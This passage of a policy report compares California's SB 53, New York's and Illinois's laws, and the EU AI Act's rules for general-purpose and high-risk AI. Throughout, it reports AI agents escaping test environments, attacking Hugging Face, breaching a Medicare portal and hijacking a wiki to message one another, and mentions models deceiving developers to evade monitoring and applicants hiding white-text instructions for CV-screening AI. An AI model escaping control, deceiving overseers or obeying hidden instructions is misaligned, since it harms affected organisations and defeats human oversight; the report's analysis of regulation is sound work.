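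3. **A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.** OpenAI lost control, again without reported injuries.
4. **A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.** This part excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

Only the fourth part might have applied. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity abilities, so the exclusion would not help it unless it had designed the test to provoke deception. Hundreds of agents attacking another company also looks like evidence of a higher risk. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or used a weakness that nobody was watching. The state took the narrower reading, though a cautious company might have reported the attack anyway.

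The legislature's stated purpose was to inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". But the first three parts of the definition apply only after someone has been hurt or the damage is enormous, so they give little warning. If an agent escaped from a test, copied a million patient records from a hospital and caused $300 million in damage without injuring anyone, its developer would not have to report the incident under SB 53 unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

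SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. Wiener told Pho's newspaper, Mission Local, that the narrower law had been a mistake. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a model was deployed in a high-risk setting, but OpenAI had not deployed these models.

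A wider definition alone would not have been enough. The 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and for weeks OpenAI allegedly missed signs that its agents had left the test environment. A reporting duty is useful only if the company also monitors its models, and SB 53 leaves that monitoring to the company's own framework.

Delay was also a problem in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Even with a better definition, SB 53 would not have helped, because companies send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which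 keeps them confidential, and the act gives victims no right to hear about an incident.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was able to act against OpenAI without SB 53. He opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 15 November. The front page of the complaint cites two general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, and lists civil penalties and a court order as the remedies sought. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

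The lawsuit supports the view that existing law can be applied to AI companies, and in this case it may be more powerful than SB 53. A judge who finds a public nuisance can order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. But in a nuisance case, a court must decide after the attack what OpenAI should have done. The lawsuit also depended on the state knowing about the attack, which it did because the companies involved chose to disclose it.

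### Who checks what companies report

SB 53's whistleblower protections are meant to fill some of these gaps. A developer may not punish a *covered employee* for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

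The act's new whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. For example, an engineer who maintains the computers on which a company runs its tests might notice that models could reach the internet. Managing safety risks is not part of the engineer's job, so the new protection probably would not apply.

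An older California law still protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, including violations of SB 53, so "illusion" is too strong a word. But the engineer may have seen something dangerous that is legal, and the new clauses matter most in that situation. Extending them to everyone who works on frontier models would burden honest companies very little.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the approach behind SB 53 "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a way to ease an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a role in verifying it. That evidence can later inform stricter rules.

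So far the law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports from developers and members of the public. But the act does not let the office inspect a model or order a test, as the EU's regulator can. The office also cannot require an outside evaluator. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs better capacity to evaluate models and should ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

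The report also lists its contributors' later jobs. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and Ball, one of the advisers, has joined OpenAI. Dickinson's worry about officials and companies drawing on the same small pool of experts applies here, though these moves are not evidence that anyone's judgment was biased.

From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Given how the law defines an incident, the first incident summary could be very short, but that would not mean that little went wrong in 2026.

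### New York and Illinois

Two other states have copied most of California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the three laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The accounting firm KPMG describes how the states' laws differ.

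| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Safety framework and incident reports | Required | Required | Required |
| Main authority | Office of Emergency Services, with the attorney general enforcing | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general |
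| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). New York kept its shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations.

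Similar laws let companies write one framework for all three states. They also weaken a main argument for the bills in Congress that would override state laws, which is that states are creating a patchwork of conflicting rules. But similar laws can also share the same gaps. KPMG's description of a critical safety incident closely follows California's definition, so the other states would probably have missed the Hugging Face attack too.

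Illinois's audits are the most important addition. An auditor checking whether OpenAI had followed its framework should have noticed the missing risk tiers without a nonprofit having to look. But a compliance audit only checks whether a company kept its promises, so a company that made weak ones can still pass.

In the American Enterprise Institute's report, John Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Experience in California mostly supports this view. A detailed rule written in 2024 might well have concentrated on chatbots helping people make weapons and overlooked agents escaping from tests. However, the definition of an incident is also a detailed rule, and it became outdated within seven months.

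### OpenAI's request and California's next steps

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed a year earlier. Constantin calls it the first major AI laboratory to do so. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models while developers were still training or evaluating them, and to require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from bypassing internal controls.

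OpenAI proposed to define these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would fix the worst problem with the current definition, because an incident would count even if nobody was hurt. The proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack and would presumably fit the Medicare breach too. But it is narrow, and might not cover an agent that disabled its own monitoring or copied itself to another computer within the company, although either act could be an early sign of a much larger failure.

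OpenAI made the request while the attorney general was investigating, so a sceptic could say it wanted credit for a rule that was coming anyway. The race described in Section 1 suggests a less cynical explanation. OpenAI was already bearing the burden of closer monitoring after the attack, and a legal duty would put a similar burden on its rivals. In either case, the request deserves to be judged on its merits.

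On 9 September, Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, similar to Ball's licensed private certifiers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. OpenAI supported both laws. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. California did not adopt OpenAI's proposed definition that autumn, and neither law gives the state the wider incident reports that OpenAI had asked for.

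On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

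- The state would set minimum safety standards that all AI companies must meet.
- Companies would need independent testing while they train, develop and deploy a model.
- They would have to report more kinds of incident.
- They would need verified procedures for shutting models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

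The first two would address SB 53's main weaknesses: companies choose their own promises, and nobody has to check them. The shutdown procedures and outside checks also bring back much of what SB 1047 would have required. One of the four expert advisers was Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of Askell and colleagues' paper.

The recommendations would require officials to know much more than SB 53 requires them to know. To set minimum standards, officials would have to decide which tests a model must pass, when even developers were surprised in July. An emergency shutdown would work for models on a company's own servers, but not for copies that others have downloaded. A limit on self-improvement would need a definition, because developers already use AI in their research and it is hard to say when human input stops mattering. These are reasons to let an agency revise the standards often, and perhaps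 to begin with independent testing, which would provide some of the knowledge officials lack.

None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Becerra wants trust to come from verification, "not pinky promises". The deadline for the state's register of auditors is 1 January 2029, though Newsom has told agencies to work faster. If the legislature made independent testing compulsory in 2027, companies might still have to choose their testers before the state had decided who was qualified.

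## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

California's officials depend largely on what developers write about themselves, while officials in the European Union can also demand documents, test a model and order its developer to take it off the market. These powers come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, which handles enforcement, has so far mainly asked questions.

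A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. They cover the model itself, whereas the Act's rules on high-risk systems cover particular uses, such as hiring.

### Two tiers of duty

Article 53 of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

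1. Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request.
2. Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets authors and publishers opt out of having their work used for training.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.

The summary follows a Commission template. *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), explains that a provider must list the main data collections it used. For material copied from the web, large companies must name the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content taken. A national newspaper could probably find out that a developer had used its website, but a photographer with a small site probably could not.

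The second tier covers models with *systemic risk*, which the Act defines as a risk that comes from the abilities of the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on them. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

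The tiers depend mainly on the computing power used in training. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers often estimate the number of operations as 6 × the number of parameters (the values a model learns) × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The models in this table are hypothetical.

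| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Position in the EU | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 5 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Probably not covered | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | First tier | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Systemic risk presumed | No |
| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Systemic risk presumed | Yes |

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, but it can argue that the model is not dangerous enough for the second tier. The Commission can also put a smaller model in that tier based on its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law. These powers partly address Ball's objection that such thresholds become outdated, though the Commission still has to notice the problem and act on it.

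The EU has no revenue test like California's, so a start-up with few customers and a very capable model has the same basic duties as Google. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the documentation required by the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. According to EUbusiness, companies have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

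### What the code of practice adds

Article 55 does not explain how much testing is enough or how soon "without undue delay" is. The Act therefore provides for a *code of practice*, a detailed document that companies may sign and follow to show they are meeting their duties. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, which began in September 2024. About 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others took part. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began.

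The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for the technical documentation. The copyright chapter deals mainly with how companies collect text and images from the web. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk and is by far the longest.

Suppose a company that has signed the code trains the third model in the table. It has to take these steps:

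1. It writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and states which ones it will accept.
2. It assesses the model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks.
3. It gets outside evaluators to test the model. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.
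4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own framework. If they are not, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model explaining that decision.
6. After release, it watches for new risks and reports serious incidents.

The company sets its own limits, as it did under the Seoul commitments and does in California. It can release the model without the AI Office's approval, but the office receives a fuller account than the public does in California. The framework that OpenAI published to satisfy SB 53 uses the code's four categories of risk. If OpenAI did leave out the risk tiers that the Midas Project could not find, the AI Office should be able to find out from the reports or by asking OpenAI.

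The public sees less of companies' safety documentation in Europe than in California. A company that signs the code has to publish a summary of its framework and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, a nonprofit can compare a company's framework with what the company did, but in Europe that work falls mostly to officials.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, depending on their severity. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then provide updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.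 Unlike California's law, the code covers cyberattacks even if no one is hurt. As in California, the deadlines start only when the company knows about the incident.

### How the text changed

The most important dispute during drafting was over which risks companies had to assess. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. Companies objected that the drafts went further than the Act, and by February 2025 executives at Google and Meta had criticised them in public. The third draft, in March, cut the compulsory list to the present four and moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to an optional list.

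Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act told the Commission that narrowing the law in this way was "dangerous" and "undemocratic". The final text partly met their objection. A company must now consider fundamental rights when it looks for other systemic risks, but it does not have to conclude that any risk to those rights is systemic.

The shorter list had a reasonable legal argument behind it. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and a small, crude model can discriminate as badly as a large one. But the same definition expressly mentions effects on fundamental rights, so the law did not require the drafters to remove them from the compulsory assessment. The drafters chose to do so, which also saved companies work.

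Authors and publishers lost an important protection too. Under the third draft, a developer that obtained a dataset from someone else had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier had respected opt-outs. The final text dropped this requirement. It strengthens the duty to keep web crawlers away from piracy sites, but the duty covers only sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. A coalition of rights holders' organisations called the result a betrayal of the Act's objectives.

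Safety researchers were more successful, because the final text requires the outside testing they had pressed for. However, the exception for "similarly safe" models may let some companies avoid it.

Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that the drafters had given model developers privileged access through separate workshops. Developers know things about their models that drafters need to learn, as Shavell's analysis would suggest. Developers also had unusual bargaining power, because a code that no large company signed would have been of little use. The Act let the Commission impose common rules itself if the code failed, but it would have had to write them in a hurry.

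### Who signed and what it changed

In August 2025, the Commission published the first list of companies that had signed the code. It had more than 20 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no large Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

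Refusing to sign the code does not exempt a company from the law. Meta has the same duties as Google, and xAI still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Google can rely on the code to show that it complies, and the AI Office will concentrate on checking whether Google follows it. Meta instead has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission warned that companies in this position may receive more requests for information.

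The Commission can still find that a company that signed the code has broken the Act, though it must take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. It also promised that, during the first year, it would treat companies that had signed but not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative.

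OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* asks for a "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based approach" to the Act. That request is sensible for a small company with a translation model, but less convincing for developers in the second tier, because the law already reserves its heavier duties for them.

### The powers in force since August 2026

Before August 2026 the AI Office could ask to see a model, but a developer could refuse. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was under pressure to provide its Mythos model. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Anthropic did offer ENISA access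 to Mythos.

The Commission now has four powers over providers of general-purpose models:

1. **Demand information (Article 91).** It can require documents and answers by a set date.
2. **Evaluate a model (Article 92).** It can do this if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests.
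3. **Order changes (Article 93).** It can tell a company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict sales of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. **Impose fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the company can challenge the fine in court.

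A company can also be fined for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers, or refusing access to its model. Otherwise, a developer might accept a small penalty for withholding documents to avoid a large one for what they would reveal. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out the procedural rules, which entered into force on 10 August. They cover how companies must provide access, how the Commission chooses experts, and how companies can reply to preliminary findings.

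Like the emergency shutdowns proposed in California, an order to withdraw a model would not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

### The first requests

The Commission confirmed on 1 September 2026 that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect.

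Only some of these companies had to explain their safety practices, although some accounts give the impression that all did. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described two sets of questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, which Virkkunen said went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal enquiries. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others.

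The security questions covered three subjects:

- how companies stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' advice
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

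The requests are a preliminary step and do not mean that a company has broken the law. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. The Commission had announced no findings, orders or fines by early December, and it has not published any of the answers. The copyright requests do show that many companies had ignored a duty, already a year old, to publish a summary on a standard form. This is one of the Act's simplest requirements, so it is a poor sign for compliance with the harder ones.

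In October the Commission turned to particular incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's escapes from test environments. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the office had found the documents the companies gave it voluntarily insufficient. Insufficient information is one of the grounds for an evaluation under Article 92, so the Commission may be preparing to examine a model itself, though it has not announced that it will.

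### Whether the rules reach models in testing

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping from tests, and called it a stretch to treat an escape as putting a product into service. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes a similar point in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), arguing that the Act is product legislation and that its central concepts assume somebody has placed a product on the market.

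The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement. An unnamed official gave Euronews a narrower account, saying that the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing but would if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as it believes happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

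The Act's text partly supports each side. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, which would make little sense if development were wholly exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI chose to test its agents on Hugging Face.

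The Commission would have a stronger case if OpenAI was already offering the same version of the model in Europe, because the company could then hardly claim that the model had not reached the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. However, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission declined to comment on which versions were available in the EU.

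If the courts side with Scannell, the EU's rules will have a gap for models in testing, much as California's do. The Commission could still ask a company how it protects the models it sells, and the answers would probably reveal much about its test environments. But it could not punish the company for the escape itself under these rules.

Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. OpenAI did file a report about another incident, in which its agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts, and used the site to message one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the Commission would not reveal when the report arrived. Without that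 date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Act's standard of "without undue delay". According to Reuters, company leaders knew about the wiki weeks before OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident in September.

The Commission believes the Act required OpenAI to file a report in the RubyGems case. If so, OpenAI broke the law before the Commission had the power to fine it, and the Commission has not announced any action since. If the Act did not apply to the test, OpenAI did not have to report it.

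### How large the fines could be

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, whereas California's is fixed at $1 million per violation of SB 53. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at the same rate. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be about $2 billion. California's attorney general would have to prove about 2,000 violations to reach the same sum.

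This comparison needs correcting because the EU bases the maximum fine on revenue from the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion a year at that rate. The maximum fine in 2026 would therefore be much lower than the company's current size suggests.

| Yearly revenue | Maximum EU fine | Maximum under SB 53, per violation |
|---|---|---|
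| $68 billion | About $2.04 billion | $1 million |
| $5.6 billion | About $168 million | $1 million |
| $50 million | €15 million | None |

The €15 million figure matters only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A fine of that size could ruin a small start-up, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

In the race described in Section 1, each firm gained $150 million by hurrying. Suppose hurrying meant skipping an evaluation that the Act requires. A company with $68 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of $2.04 billion, so it would be deterred if it saw more than about a 7.4 per cent chance of that fine. A company with $5.6 billion in turnover would be deterred only if the chance were above 89 per cent. The EU's fines are therefore large enough to change a big company's decision, but a fast-growing company has less to fear until its reported turnover reflects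 its growth.

An order to withdraw a model could cost more than a fine. If a company earned a fifth of its $68 billion annual revenue in the EU, three months without those sales would cost it $3.4 billion. Regnier mentioned this power publicly in September when asked about OpenAI's agents, and told developers it was "high time" they got "their house in order". But a withdrawal would hurt European businesses that had built products on the model, so the Commission is likely to order one only in an extreme case.

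Withdrawal may also be the wrong remedy for an escape. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can simply say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit suggests that regulators specify safeguards instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has solved the problem.

### Enough people to use the powers

The AI Office needs people who can judge whether a company's answers are true. Stan reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. In an earlier reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office. The two figures may cover different groups. By either figure, the office had only about one safety specialist for each company that received its first requests.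 Anthropic moved nearly three times as many technical employees when it delayed its next model.

Companies do most of the testing themselves, so the office needs only enough experts to notice a weak assessment and repeat the most important tests. It can also get outside help. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can formally warn the office about a systemic risk. The Commission has also sought contractors to help evaluate AI agents, and in its *Call for participants* it asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations". The name suggests evaluators working inside companies, as Amodei has proposed.

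The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's members warned that leading companies were building more powerful models without adequate security, and that many incidents may go unreported. The panel met again on 23 November. Its members are part-time advisers and cannot replace permanent staff who know a company's systems well.

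More staff would not help if companies kept incidents from the office. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. He wants the office to use its powers more actively, and told Soares that the Commission must give the office the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately.

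The Commission also takes complaints from the public about suspected violations and confidential reports from people who work with AI developers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) allows complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may be especially useful informants because they test the models in their own products and lose money when the documentation is wrong. But they also depend on the developer for access to the model, so they have a reason to keep quiet.

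## The European Union's postponed rules for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will affect many more businesses than its rules for general-purpose models, which bind a fairly small number of developers. Those affected include banks, hospitals, schools and any employer that sorts CVs with software. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the *AI Omnibus* came into force six days earlier and postponed them by sixteen months.

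### Four levels of risk

The Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and the European Commission describes four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | What the Act requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use them | February 2025 (sexual-image generators: December 2026) |
| High | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring, AI in surgical robots | Conditions before and after sale | December 2027 or August 2028 |
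| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output | August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters | Almost nothing | |

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use may be on a list called Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Or it may be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law.

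The Act's original text, which ETO AGORA reproduces, lets a developer argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not, because a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, always counts as high-risk. A European employer therefore can't escape the rules by giving the software's score less weight in its decision, as an employer in New York City can.

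### A CV-sorting product from developer to employer

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose 500 people to interview out of 10,000. From December 2027, the software company will have six main tasks before it can sell a new tool of this kind:

1. **Risk management.** It lists the ways the tool could foreseeably harm people, including through misuse, such as recruiters who never look below the top 50 scores. It reduces these risks and tests the tool against measures it chose in advance.
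2. **Data quality.** It checks that its training data are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. If most of the past employees in the data were men, it has to look for the resulting bias and deal with it.
3. **Records.** It writes technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years, and makes the tool log its own operation automatically.
4. **Instructions.** It tells employers how accurate the tool is, what its limits are and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.
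5. **Human oversight.** It designs the tool so that a recruiter can understand a score, overrule it or stop the tool.
6. **Accuracy and security.** It makes the tool perform consistently and resist manipulation, for instance by applicants who hide instructions to the AI in white text on a white page.

The company then carries out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the product meets the law. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that developers of most systems on the Annex III list do this themselves. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, which need an outside assessor if the developer has not fully applied official technical standards. In the internal check, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer verifies its quality management system, compares its documentation with the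 Act's requirements, and checks its design process. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that also appears on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database.

This self-assessment is probably the weakest part of the design. The Act requires the developer to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but sets no minimum impact ratio or accuracy, so a company that found a ratio of 0.72 between women and men could decide that this was acceptable. New York at least requires an independent auditor. However, the European developer must look for the cause of the gap, and an authority can demand its records. The Commission can also make outside assessment compulsory for more systems without a new law.

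The supermarket has fewer duties, listed in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the instructions, put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities. A rejected applicant can ask the supermarket to explain the tool's role in the decision, but has no right to see the developer's assessment.

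According to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, public authorities and companies that assess creditworthiness or set insurance prices must study a high-risk AI tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. This duty does not apply to private employers.

An employer can also become a provider without intending to. If the supermarket's personnel department set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, the supermarket would be changing the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. It would then have all the obligations that the software company has, even though it has never seen the training data. Many employers may not expect this, because a chatbot is quick to set up.

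### Why the EU postponed the rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, officially attributes the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards. A developer that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. For the CV company, a standard could settle how to test for bias and how much documentation is enough. Without one, the company has to work out what "sufficiently representative" means, and the authorities may disagree. The process also gives industry influence over the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that most members of the main committee worked for companies or consultancies.

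Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act's negotiation in the European Parliament, gives more weight to the national authorities. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, she points out that only the enforcement structure is legally necessary. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement was, according to a parliamentary briefing that Yicai cites. The Commission also missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The guidelines were still a draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

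Companies had pressed for a delay months before the Commission proposed one on 19 November 2025. In July more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and its spokesman said "there is no stop the clock". In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. His 2024 report had blamed regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back AI in industry, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the Commission's retreat.

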